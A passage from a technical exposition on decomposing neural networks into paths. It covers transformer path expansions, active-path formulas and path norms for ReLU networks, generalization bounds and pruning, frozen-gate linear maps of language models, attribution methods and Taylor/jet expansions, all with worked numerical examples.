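"Attention Is Not All You Need" also argues that transformers with a residual stream must rely heavily on short paths, since long ones lose the differences between tokens. This inference is weaker than the paper's theorem, because the cubic rate depends on each layer computing its attention from a stream that has already partly collapsed. In a full transformer, the attention patterns along a long path are computed from the complete stream, where the direct path preserves differences between tokens. The long path then loses those differences only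 through the averaging done by its attention patterns, and some patterns average very little. For example, a virtual head built from two previous-token heads preserves nearly all the differences between positions.

### Testing paths of one length at a time

Dong and colleagues also tested short and long paths directly, in small models with six layers trained on three tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Heads per layer | Accuracy with paths of order one |
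|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | give each token of 500 sentences its assigned random binary label | 2 | above 0.8 |
| Sorting | put 8 letters, drawn from an alphabet of 10, in order | 2 | about 0.6 |
| Convex hull | say which of 10 points in the plane lie on the outer boundary | 3 | about 0.65 |

Each model was trained normally, with all paths active. The terms from a random set of paths of the same length were then summed, normalized and used alone to make predictions. Paths of length one did well on memorization and clearly better than guessing on sorting. Accuracy fell as the paths got longer, and the longest did little better than chance. The differences were smaller on the convex hull task, where always giving the more common answer already does fairly well.

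The direct path carried no useful information on any of these tasks, probably because they require comparing tokens or using the whole sentence. In language modelling the direct path does help, since the current word alone gives a good deal of information about the next one. So even the relative ranking of order zero and order one depends on the task.

A set of paths may be useless alone and still correct the errors of the others, so the test by Dong and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that a transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths. Suppose the short paths favour the right answer by 3 logits on eight of ten texts and the wrong answer by 1 logit on the other two. Suppose also that the long paths favour the right answer by 2 logits on those two texts and on three of the others, and the wrong answer by 1 logit on the remaining five. Alone, the long paths get five of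 ten right, no better than guessing between two answers. Adding them to the short paths raises the score from eight to ten.

Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the paths of each order to all the shorter paths. Applying the same procedure to the three trained models would show how much accuracy falls when only the long paths are missing, as they are when the expansion is cut off.

### When composed heads matter

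The models that Adhikari trained on the task with names show that the order at which the expansion can be cut off can differ between two models that do the same task. The one-layer model with two heads has only three paths, none above order one, and gets every case right. The two-layer model with one head per layer has a fourth path, the virtual head, which has order two. Adhikari's value-side ablation lowered accuracy by about 93 percent and left exactly the orders that run 3 includes.

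The attention patterns suggest how the virtual head works. In the first layer, the third name's position shifts its attention between the first two names, depending on which of them the third name repeats. In the second layer, the final position attends mainly to the third name's position, and the second head moves the information that the first head gathered there about the other names to the end. Cutting off the expansion at order one keeps the second head's attention but leaves only the third name's own embedding to copy, and that name is always the wrong answer.

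The two-layer model could in principle have avoided this. If its heads had used separate halves of the eight-dimensional stream, it would have worked like the one-layer model. Training produced the composed solution instead, which Adhikari suggests may be easier to find. The models differ in more than depth, because each head has eight dimensions to work with in the two-layer model and only four in the one-layer model. Still, the comparison shows that we can't infer from the task how many orders a model needs.

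Research on language models suggests that composition happens through attention scores, and a cut-off on the logit paths can't detect this. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested accounts of the induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. A simple account, close to the standard one with a previous-token head, explained 35 percent of the loss, while a slightly more general one explained 89 percent. An account with few paths can therefore identify the right mechanism but miss much of what the heads do.

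*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced how earlier heads in GPT-2 determine where later heads attend when the model must choose the correct one of two names. A few earlier heads were usually enough to explain a later head's output. The researchers linked the heads into a graph in which each edge is a direct effect of one head on another's attention scores, and found that the paths through this graph generally affected GPT-2's ability to do the task.

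## ReLU networks as sums over active paths, and path norms

The derivation for transformers left out nonlinear units such as ReLU. A ReLU network can still be written exactly as a sum over paths if we first run it on the input and record which units are on.

### The active-path formula

A ReLU unit multiplies its total input $z$ by a gate:

$$\text{relu}(z) = g\,z, \qquad g = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

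The gate depends on the total $z$, but it multiplies every contribution to $z$ by the same number. Contributions of 3 and −1 both pass through unchanged because their sum is positive, while the 1 and −1 of the earlier example are both multiplied by 0.

With the gates recorded, each layer is a weight matrix $W_\ell$ followed by a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying out these matrices gives output $k$ of an $L$-layer network without biases as

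$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i_0, \dots, i_{L-1}} x_{i_0} \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell(i_{\ell-1}, i_\ell) \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} g_\ell(i_\ell), \qquad i_L = k.$$

Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, write the network in essentially this form. Each path term is the input value times the weights along the path, times 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 otherwise.

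Take the network $f(x) = 3\,\text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) - 2\,\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$, which has two inputs, two hidden units and four paths.

| Path | Product of weights | Term at (2, 1) | Term at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ through unit 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| $x_2$ through unit 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| $x_1$ through unit 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| $x_2$ through unit 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Sum | | −3 | −6 |

At (2, 1), the units receive 1 and 3, so both are on. At (1, 2), unit 1 receives −1 and switches off, which removes both paths through it. Computing the function directly gives the same outputs, −3 and −6.

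Where both units are on, the network equals $x_1 - 5x_2$, whose coefficients are the sums of path products $3 - 2$ and $-3 - 2$. Where only unit 2 is on, it equals $-2x_1 - 2x_2$. A single path's term can jump at the border between two such regions. Just to one side of the border near (1, 1), the two paths through unit 1 contribute about 3 and −3, and just to the other side they contribute nothing. The output doesn't jump, because the two terms cancel at the border.

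A frozen attention pattern acts as a similar gate. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) proves that if the attention patterns stay the same, doubling the input of an attention-only stack doubles its output.

### Separating the weights from the gates

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, split the formula into two objects. The path-lifting $\Phi(\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per path, the product of the weights along it. It depends on the parameters $\theta$ and not on the input. The path-activation matrix $A(\theta, x)$ has one row per path and one column per input coordinate. It has a 1 where the path starts at that input and all its units are on, and a 0 everywhere else. The output is their combination:

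$$f(x) = \langle \Phi(\theta),\, A(\theta, x)\,x \rangle.$$

In the example, $\Phi = (3, -3, -2, -2)$, and

$$A(2,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1\\1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A(1,2) = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\0&0\\1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We can't determine from the path-lifting alone which paths are active. If we assumed they all were, we would predict −9 at (1, 2) instead of −6.

The path-lifting doesn't even determine the function. Flipping the signs of all three weights at unit 1 gives $g(x) = -3\,\text{relu}(x_2 - x_1) - 2\,\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$. Each path through unit 1 contains two flipped weights, so its product stays the same and $g$ has the same path-lifting as $f$. But unit 1 is now on where it was off and off where it was on, so $g(2, 1)$ is −6 while $f(2, 1)$ is −3. The path-lifting and the signs of all the weights together determine the function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization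 Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair in place of the weights.

### The path norm

The L1 path norm is the sum of the absolute values in the path-lifting, which is $3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10$ in the example. The L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$.

A path norm doesn't change when a unit's weights are rescaled, unlike a norm of the weights. For any positive $\lambda$, $\text{relu}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\text{relu}(z)$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ leaves the function unchanged. With $\lambda = 10$, the first part of the example becomes $0.3\,\text{relu}(10x_1 - 10x_2)$. The squared weights at unit 1 now add to 200.09 instead of 11, but the path products are still 3 and −3.

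Listing all paths would be hopeless in a large network. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, put their number at about $10^{53}$ for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million parameters. Fortunately, one forward pass gives the path norm. Replace every weight by its absolute value and set every input to 1:

$$3\,\text{relu}(1 + 1) + 2\,\text{relu}(1 + 1) = 10.$$

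Because no negative numbers remain, the gates remove nothing, and the active-path formula sums the absolute values of the path products. Squaring the weights instead and taking the square root of the result gives the L2 norm.

The path norm limits how quickly the output can change. For a network with one output,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|\Phi(\theta)\|_1\, \max_i |x_i - x'_i|.$$

If each input in the example changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 1. Such a limit on the rate of change is called a Lipschitz bound.

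Multiplying the layers' norms together also gives a Lipschitz bound. With the largest row sum of absolute weights as the norm, the product in the example is $2 \times 5 = 10$, the same as the path norm. After the rescaling by 10, the product is $20 \times 2.3 = 46$. Gonon and colleagues prove that the path norm is never larger than this product, and that a suitable rescaling makes the two equal. The product can also be huge when the path norm is zero. This happens if one unit has large incoming weights but no outgoing ones, and another has large outgoing weights but no incoming ones.

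### Path-SGD, basis paths and later training methods

In 2015, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro used path norms in a training method called Path-SGD. Ordinary gradient descent does not account for the rescaling symmetry. After the rescaling by 10, unit 1's outgoing weight is ten times smaller, but the gradient for that weight is ten times larger. As *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains, Path-SGD measures the length of a step by how much the path products change instead of how much the weights change.

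In the L2 version, this means dividing each weight's gradient by a sum over the paths through that weight, where each path contributes the squared product of its other weights. For unit 1's outgoing weight, the sum is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ before the rescaling and $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$ after it. The gradient is also ten times larger after the rescaling, so the step is ten times smaller, in proportion to the weight, and the function changes as it did before.

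Zheng and colleagues objected that the path norm counts every path as if it were free to vary. Consider a hidden unit with three inputs and two outputs. It has six paths but only five weights, and rescaling makes one of those redundant, so four path products determine the other two. If $p_{ij}$ is the product from input $i$ to output $j$, then

$$p_{22} = \frac{p_{12}\,p_{21}}{p_{11}}.$$

They call such a determining set the basis paths. Their basis-path norm keeps products that appear in numerators from becoming too large, and products that appear in denominators from becoming too large or too small.

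In their experiments, the ordinary path norm tracked the gap between training and test error well in small networks, but less well as width and depth grew. The basis-path norm tracked it more consistently, and penalizing this norm during training also improved test accuracy on film recommendations and image classification. But at a fixed value of the norm, their theoretical bound still grows exponentially with depth, so the evidence supports using the norm to compare networks more than to guarantee a limit on their error.

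Later work uses the path-lifting to analyse training. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the sum of each ReLU unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights stays constant. For unit 1 in the example, this difference is $9 - 2 = 7$. If we know only this difference and the path products 3 and −3, we can recover the squared outgoing weight $a$. The squared path products sum to 18, so $a - 18/a = 7$, and the only positive solution is 9. The path products and the initial weights therefore determine the current weights up to sign.

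In *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) generalize this to ReLU networks of any depth. They prove that, for a dense set of starting weights, one can describe training entirely as a motion of the path-lifting.

Lebeurrier and colleagues apply the idea before training. Their method, PathCond, rescales the initial weights so that gradient descent on the weights changes the path products roughly as gradient descent on the products would. Comparing the two exactly requires a matrix with a row and a column for every path, but PathCond's criterion requires only one number per weight, and a single backward pass computes them all. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached 99 percent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs. A convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 80 percent, compared with 77 percent without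 the rescaling. Computing the rescaling took at most about as long as one training epoch.

### Skip connections, biases and max-pooling

The theory covered only simple networks until Gonon and colleagues extended the path-lifting to any ReLU network whose connections contain no loops, and added three components that image classifiers use.

Each bias starts its own path, as in the transformer expansion. If unit 1 in the example had a bias of 0.5, the network would have a fifth path, with the product $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$.

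A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs. A path through it is active only if it enters through the largest input, with ties going to the first input in a fixed order. In the one-pass computation, a maximum would let one path through and drop the rest, so Gonon and colleagues replace it with a sum before running the pass.

**Skip connections.** These add paths that bypass some units. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, give a small example with two residual blocks and a single number as input:

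$$f(x) = x + u\,\text{relu}(vx) + s\,\text{relu}\big(t\,(x + u\,\text{relu}(vx))\big).$$

If $u$, $v$, $t$ and $x$ are all positive, both units are on and the output is $x + uvx + stx + stuvx$. These are the same four groups of terms as in a two-layer attention-only transformer: the direct path, each block alone, and both blocks in sequence. If $x$ is negative instead, both units are off and only the direct path remains. Recording the gates on a given input therefore lets us separate routes that can't be separated for nonlinear blocks in general.

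### How loose the bounds are on ImageNet

Gonon and colleagues also used the path norm to bound the generalization gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. For $n$ training examples, their bound on the expected gap is

$$\frac{4\sigma}{n}\; C\, L\, \|\Phi(\theta)\|_1,$$

where the largest path norm among the parameters that training may choose takes the place of $\|\Phi(\theta)\|_1$. The constant $L$ is $\sqrt{2}$ for the usual classification loss, $\sigma$ measures the size of the inputs and grows like $\sqrt{n}$, and $C$ grows roughly with the square root of depth. Neyshabur and colleagues' bound from 2015 contained a factor of $2^D$ for a network of depth $D$, so this dependence on depth is much milder.

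They evaluated the bound on ResNets trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For ResNet-18, with about 1.27 million training images, the factor in front of $L\,\|\Phi(\theta)\|_1$ is about 0.088. The training loss of these networks is between 1 and 2, so the bound is informative only if the path norm is around 10 or less. The measured norms were as follows.

| Network | L1 path norm | L2 path norm | L4 path norm |
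|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 250 | 7.2 × 10^−6 |
| ResNet-34 | overflow | 110 | 4.9 × 10^−6 |
| ResNet-50 | overflow | 2.0 × 10^8 | 6.7 × 10^−4 |
| ResNet-101 | overflow | 2.9 × 10^9 | 3.0 × 10^−4 |
| ResNet-152 | overflow | 8.9 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^−4 |

For ResNet-18, the bound on the gap is about 10^29, while the actual gap is around 1. For the deeper networks, the L1 norm exceeded the range of 32-bit arithmetic. The L2 and L4 norms are far smaller, but the theorem doesn't hold with them in place of the L1 norm.

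Setting weights to zero lowers the path norm, because each zero removes every path through that weight. Gonon and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 in 19 rounds, and its L1 path norm fell from about 10^30 to about 10^17. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network had better test accuracy than the original, so a network can perform well with a much smaller path norm. However, 10^17 is still too large to give a useful guarantee.

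### Why absolute values hide cancellation

In the small example, the path norm is 10, but the output can never change by more than 6 times the largest change in an input. When both units are on, the function is $x_1 - 5x_2$, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 6. The paths from $x_1$ have products 3 and −2, which add up to a slope of 1 but contribute 5 to the path norm because it sums their absolute values.

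Cancelling paths can make the L1 path norm as large as we like without changing the function. For example, adding two units that compute $100\,\text{relu}(x_1)$ and $-100\,\text{relu}(x_1)$ raises the norm from 10 to 210, even though they cancel on every input. The norm sums the absolute values of the path weights, so it counts both units in full, while the network's slopes are signed sums over active paths, in which the two units cancel.

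The gap can be enormous when there are many paths. If the path products of ResNet-18 had independent random signs, their sum would typically be about as large as the L2 path norm, 250, instead of 10^30. This is only an illustration, because the signs in a trained network aren't random. Measuring the actual cancellation requires keeping the signs.

The path norm also ignores the gates. The network $\text{relu}(x_1) + \text{relu}(-x_1)$ computes the absolute value of $x_1$, whose slope is never steeper than 1. The network's path norm is 2, because the norm counts both paths even though they are never on together. Similarly, a max-pooling unit with nine inputs lets through only one ninth of its paths, but the bound counts all of them. Gonon and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the network's slopes on typical inputs, which would account for both the gates and the signs, but they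 leave this to future work.

### Tighter bounds for smaller networks

Random initial weights already give a wide network a large path norm before it has learned anything. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore measure how far the weights have moved. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, their path norm is

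$$\sum_j |v_j|\; \|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\|_2,$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$ after training, $w_j^{(0)}$ their initial values, and $v_j$ the outgoing weight. If unit 1 in the example had started with incoming weights of 0.9 and −0.9, its share would be 0.42, compared with 4.24 if we measured from zero.

They trained networks with up to 262,144 hidden units to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and networks with up to 131,072 to tell aeroplanes from cars. Their bound stayed below 1 for a loss between 0 and 1, so it was informative even though the networks had far more weights than training images. The bound covers only networks with a single hidden layer. Each path in these networks multiplies few weights, so the absolute values can accumulate far less than in a ResNet.

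*Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) also considers networks with one hidden layer. It adds the path norm to the training loss as a penalty and derives bounds on the resulting error.

Rouchouse and colleagues start from a different type of guarantee, a PAC-Bayes bound. It applies to networks with randomly drawn weights, and it grows with the divergence between the distribution of weights after training and a distribution fixed beforehand. Rescaling the weights can make this divergence arbitrarily large without changing the functions the networks compute. The researchers prove that the bound still holds, and is never looser, if one compares distributions of path products and signs instead.

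The new divergence is hard to compute, partly because each path product multiplies several random weights. A substitute is to search for the rescaling that gives the smallest ordinary divergence. In tests on small image classifiers, this typically made the divergence about four times smaller and halved the bound, and some bounds that had been too loose to guarantee anything became informative.

### Comparing two networks, and pruning

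Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use path products to bound the effect of changing the weights. If no weight changes sign between $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the outputs differ by at most

$$\max(1,\, \max_i |x_i|)\;\|\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\|_1.$$

The second factor is the path metric. The condition on signs is necessary. The functions $f$ and $g$ above have the same path-lifting, so the path metric between them is zero, but their outputs at (2, 1) differ by 3.

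Suppose we set the weight from $x_2$ to unit 1 to zero. One path product changes from −3 to 0, so the path metric is 3. The output at (1, 1) changes from −4 to −1, a difference of 3, which equals the bound.

Pruning never flips a weight's sign, so the theorem applies. It suggests scoring each weight by the path metric between the network with and without it. This score, which Gonon and colleagues call path-magnitude, equals the sum, over all paths through the weight, of the absolute value of the path's product. The outgoing weight of unit 1 has a score of $3 + 3 = 6$, and each of its incoming weights has a score of 3. One backward pass through the path norm gives all the scores. If one prunes several weights together, the sum of their scores bounds the change in output on inputs no larger than 1.

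Standard magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. After the rescaling by 10, unit 1's outgoing weight of 0.3 is the smallest in the network, so magnitude pruning would remove it first and disable the unit. The weight's path-magnitude is still 6, the highest of any weight.

Gonon and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 with ImageNet. They removed between 10 and 80 percent of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. Without rescaling, the two methods gave the same test accuracy. When they applied random rescalings to the trained network before pruning, magnitude pruning selected different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while path-magnitude pruning selected the same weights as before. Path-magnitude pruning took 32 milliseconds to score all the weights, about ten times as long as magnitude pruning.

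The scores still don't account for cancellation. In the network with the two extra units, the outgoing weights of 100 and −100 each have a score of 100. That is appropriate if we remove only one of them, because the output can then change by as much as 100 on inputs no larger than 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but the bound for the pair is 200.

### Attention

Both papers by Gonon and colleagues exclude attention. Their proofs rely on units whose output doubles when their input doubles, and doubling a head's input also changes its attention weights. Lebeurrier and colleagues still listed transformers as future work in 2026.

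Marcotte and colleagues give a partial counterpart in both of their papers, where they describe an attention head by its QK and OV matrices. This eliminates the redundancy in the four matrices that form them. For several attention layers, *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* lists each layer's products separately and doesn't multiply them along paths from layer to layer, so the list has no entry for a virtual attention head. A norm of this list would not be a path norm in the sense used for ReLU networks.

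*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) does sum over paths through a transformer's layers, to bound how strongly one token's vector can affect a later one. It holds the attention weights fixed, multiplies them along each path, and replaces the MLPs and normalization steps with worst-case factors. The bound depends on the input text as well as the parameters. It too adds absolute values, so two paths that cancel each other both raise the bound.

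## Carrying the expansion through MLPs and normalization

The derivation for attention-only models leaves out GPT-2's 12 MLPs and 25 normalization steps because none of them can be applied to each term of a sum separately.

### A sum over nonlinear paths that doesn't hold

In 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong called *The residual expansion* proposed a formula for a whole transformer, MLPs included:

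$$T(x) = x + \sum_i C_i(x) + \sum_{j<i} C_i\big(C_j(x)\big) + \sum_{k<j<i} C_i\big(C_j(C_k(x))\big) + \dots$$

Each $C$ is an attention head or an MLP. The post calls it very unlikely that a whole model can be understood as a sum of linear terms, and expresses the hope that these nonlinear path terms will be easier to interpret.

A commenter, Joseph Miller, showed that the formula fails even for one attention part followed by one MLP. The true output contains $\text{MLP}(x + \text{Att}(x))$, which the formula replaces with $\text{MLP}(x) + \text{MLP}(\text{Att}(x))$. The author accepted the correction.

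A simple example shows the error. Suppose the stream is a single number, the attention part multiplies it by −3, and the MLP is a ReLU. If the input is 2, attention adds −6, so the MLP receives −4 and adds 0, and the output is −4. The formula instead applies the ReLU to 2 and −6 separately, which gives $2 - 6 + 2 + 0 = -2$.

Miller pointed to two similar descriptions that are correct. One is the sum over components, in which each component acts on the full stream it receives. The other is a tree with a separate branch for every route through the model, without the claim that the branches add up to the output. When the author asked what use the tree was then, Miller replied that researchers can still intervene on single branches to find out which ones matter. The author was still unhappy with calling such a network an ensemble, because ablating one path can change what another path computes.

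Another commenter suggested that the deviations from linearity might be small, since interpolating between the weights of two trained models merges them fairly well. But that is evidence about how a model responds to changes in its weights, and the formula requires linearity in the residual stream.

The output's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, does multiply out into the $2^L$ gradient paths mentioned earlier. *Transforming Rank* (2026) groups these paths by order. An order-$k$ path through the first $m$ blocks either skips block $m$ or ends in it, so a short recurrence gives the sum for each order without listing the paths.

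These paths of influence don't add up to the output, though. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the derivative is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that the gradient paths Veit and colleagues studied are terms of a derivative, not independent routes from input to output.

### Holding every nonlinearity at its value on one input

Recording the gates turns a ReLU network into an exact sum over active paths. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extends this to modern language models. The method relies on each nonlinear operation in these models having the form $A(x)\,x$, where the multiplier $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$.

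- The activation function Swish is $x$ times a gate, $\text{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.88 and the output 1.76. GELU, which GPT-2 and Gemma 3 use, has the same form.
- Normalization multiplies the vector by one over its scale.
- An attention head multiplies the value vectors by its attention pattern.

If we hold all these multipliers at the values they took on one text, every layer becomes linear. With the normalization scale left out, the MLP at position $i$ becomes the matrix $W_{\text{out}}\, G_i\, W_{\text{in}}$, where $G_i$ is a diagonal matrix of gates. A full layer then multiplies out as before:

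$$(\text{Id} + M)(\text{Id} + H) = \text{Id} + H + M + MH,$$

where $H$ is the sum of the frozen heads and $M$ the frozen MLP. The 26^12 routes through GPT-2 that we counted earlier now correspond to actual terms of an exact sum, apart from the extra paths that start at biases and position vectors.

But these terms are harder to use than those of an attention-only model. Take a path from position $k$ through a first head, an MLP and a second head to position $i$. Its matrix is

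$$\sum_j A^{2}_{ij}\, A^{1}_{jk}\; W_{OV}^{2}\, W_{\text{out}}\, G_j\, W_{\text{in}}\, W_{OV}^{1}.$$

The gates $G_j$ differ from position to position, so we can no longer separate the product of attention patterns from the product of weight matrices. No single vocabulary table for the path works for every text.

Golden doesn't list the paths. Software for computing derivatives can treat chosen quantities as constants, and with all the multipliers treated this way, it returns what Golden calls the detached Jacobian. This consists of one matrix $J_i$ for each input token, with

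$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $y$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Each $J_i$ is the sum of all the path matrices that start at that token. In Llama 3.2 3B it has 3,072 rows and columns. Computing the full set for eight tokens took about 10 seconds.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum matched the model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, in models up to Qwen 3 14B. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gives errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic, and includes a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected if the identity is exact. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing held constant, didn't come close to reproducing the output.

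This accuracy confirms the algebra but is little evidence of how well the matrices explain the model. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / |x|^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly. Golden's matrices can be informative because they are built from the model's own weights and gates, so one has to judge them by what they contain.

Golden looked at the directions that each matrix amplifies most. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the strongest output directions correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and some of the strongest input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". The matrices also have very few strong directions. Over 100 short phrases, the effective number of dimensions for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

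In a pilot test, Golden computed such a matrix at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of another text, and mixed the result into that text's stream. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Gemma 3 12B produced text about a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture meaning. But a matrix with one dominant direction turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output vector, so the effect may not differ much from adding a fixed vector to the stream, an established way of steering a model.

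### What the frozen map leaves out

In the example with two numbers, the ReLU's gate is 0 at the input 2, so the frozen model is $x - 3x$ and gives the correct output of −4. If we remove the attention part, the frozen model predicts 2, but in the real model the gate switches on and the output is $2 + 2 = 4$.

A ReLU network applies the same linear map to a whole region of inputs until a gate switches, whereas a transformer's smooth gates, attention weights and normalization scales change with any change in the input. Golden therefore calls the model pointwise linear, and notes that the matrices become extremely different even for nearby inputs. The matrices have to be recomputed for every text.

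Golden argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so nobody needs the points in between. That is reasonable for describing one prediction, but an ablation moves the residual stream to a point that text may never produce, and the frozen map can't predict what happens there.

The frozen map also treats the gates as given, just as frozen attention patterns leave out why a head attended where it did. This omission creates an ambiguity for SwiGLU neurons, which many current models use. These neurons compute $\text{Swish}(g)\,u$, where the gate input $g$ and the content $u$ are two different linear functions of the stream. Suppose path A contributes 2 to $g$ and nothing to $u$, while path B contributes 3 to $u$ and nothing to $g$. The neuron's output is $\text{Swish}(2) \times 3 \approx 1.76 \times 3 = 5.28$.

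| Held fixed | Contribution of path A | Contribution of path B |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{Swish}(g)$ | 0 | 5.28 |
| $u$ and the ratio $\text{Swish}(g)/g$ | 5.28 | 0 |
| average of the two | 2.64 | 2.64 |

All three rows add up to the output, so we can't use completeness to decide which is right. Golden's method for SwiGLU corresponds to the first row, which gives path A no credit even though the neuron would output 0 without path A.

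### Giving credit to gates, queries and keys

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses the third row. It runs the model once and records the activations. It then carries the predicted token's row of the unembedding matrix backwards through the linearized layers. At each layer and position, this gives a direction in the stream that raises the token's logit, taking into account the effects of later layers. The contribution of any head or neuron is the dot product of its output with that direction.

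The method splits the weight equally between the gate and content sides of an MLP. In an attention head, it gives half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. Unlike the gates, the softmax has a nonzero output when its inputs are zero, so the method uses the softmax's derivative.

This use of the derivative breaks completeness. On 200 factual prompts, the normalized gap between the predicted token's logit and the contributions that reached the input was 0.73. About 2.3 percent was lost in each layer, which adds up to roughly this gap over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying each embedding by its ordinary gradient left a gap of 1.01. The contributions are therefore better suited to ranking components than to accounting for the whole logit.

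One test of the rankings replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, which should lower the probability of the correct next token. The other keeps only the top-ranked tokens, which should preserve that probability. The scores below combine both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements | 28.1 | 19.6 |
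| Answering questions about a passage | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Judging film reviews | 30.2 | 11.9 |

The results for heads and neurons were mixed. On factual statements, the method scored 123.5 and the next best scored 92.8. (A score can exceed 100 because keeping only the top components sometimes makes the correct answer more probable than in the intact model.) But on choosing the correct name from two, it scored 86.9, while ranking attention heads by activation size scored 92.9.

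The researchers also compared the method with activation patching, which replaces a component's output and reruns the model. They scored all 1,024 attention heads on the names task both ways, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. For the questions about passages, the method scored the components in 129 seconds, while patching took about an hour and a half.

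Varying the weights gives some evidence about what a fully frozen map misses. On factual statements, the ranking of heads and neurons was best when gates, queries and keys received about 80 percent of the weight. The ranking of input tokens was best when values and content received 50 to 70 percent. The even split is a compromise chosen for its performance, and no principle of credit assignment requires it. The method also drops second-order terms, so it may do worse where components interact strongly.

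### Keeping the nonlinearity with a Taylor series

A Taylor series approximates a smooth function near a point by its value there plus corrections from its derivatives. Dherin and Munn use it to derive an expansion that does hold for nonlinear blocks. If each block adds $\lambda F(h)$ to the stream and the starting vector is $z$, two blocks give

$$h_2 = z + \lambda\big(F_1(z) + F_2(z)\big) + \lambda^2 F_2'(z)\,F_1(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^3 F_2''(z)\big[F_1(z), F_1(z)\big] + \dots$$

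The leading term for the route through both blocks is $F_2'(z)\,F_1(z)$, the second block's derivative at the starting vector applied to the first block's output. The LessWrong formula would incorrectly give $F_2(F_1(z))$ for this term.

With $z = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $F_1(z) = z$ and $F_2(z) = z^2$, the first block raises the stream to 1.1. The second adds $0.1 \times 1.21$, for an output of 1.221. The terms of the series are 1, 0.2, 0.02 and 0.001, which also add up to 1.221. The LessWrong formula gives 1.201 because it omits the 0.02 from the cross term that appears when the second block squares the sum of the starting value and the first block's output.

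*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) focuses on such interactions. It examines whether the blocks' corrections and their higher-order interactions form sparse units that are active only on some inputs, rather than treating paths as outputs to be added.

### Jets

Dherin and Munn expand every block around the starting vector. In a trained transformer, the stream may be far from that vector by the later layers. Chen and colleagues instead expand each block around several points at once, one for each part of the stream they want to isolate.

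Their tool is the jet, a truncated Taylor series viewed as a function. The $k$-jet of $f$ at a base point $x_0$ is

$$J^k f(x_0)(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j!}\, D^j f(x_0)\,(x - x_0)^{\otimes j},$$

where $D^j f$ contains the $j$-th derivatives. The 0-jet is the constant $f(x_0)$, and the 1-jet is the tangent at $x_0$.

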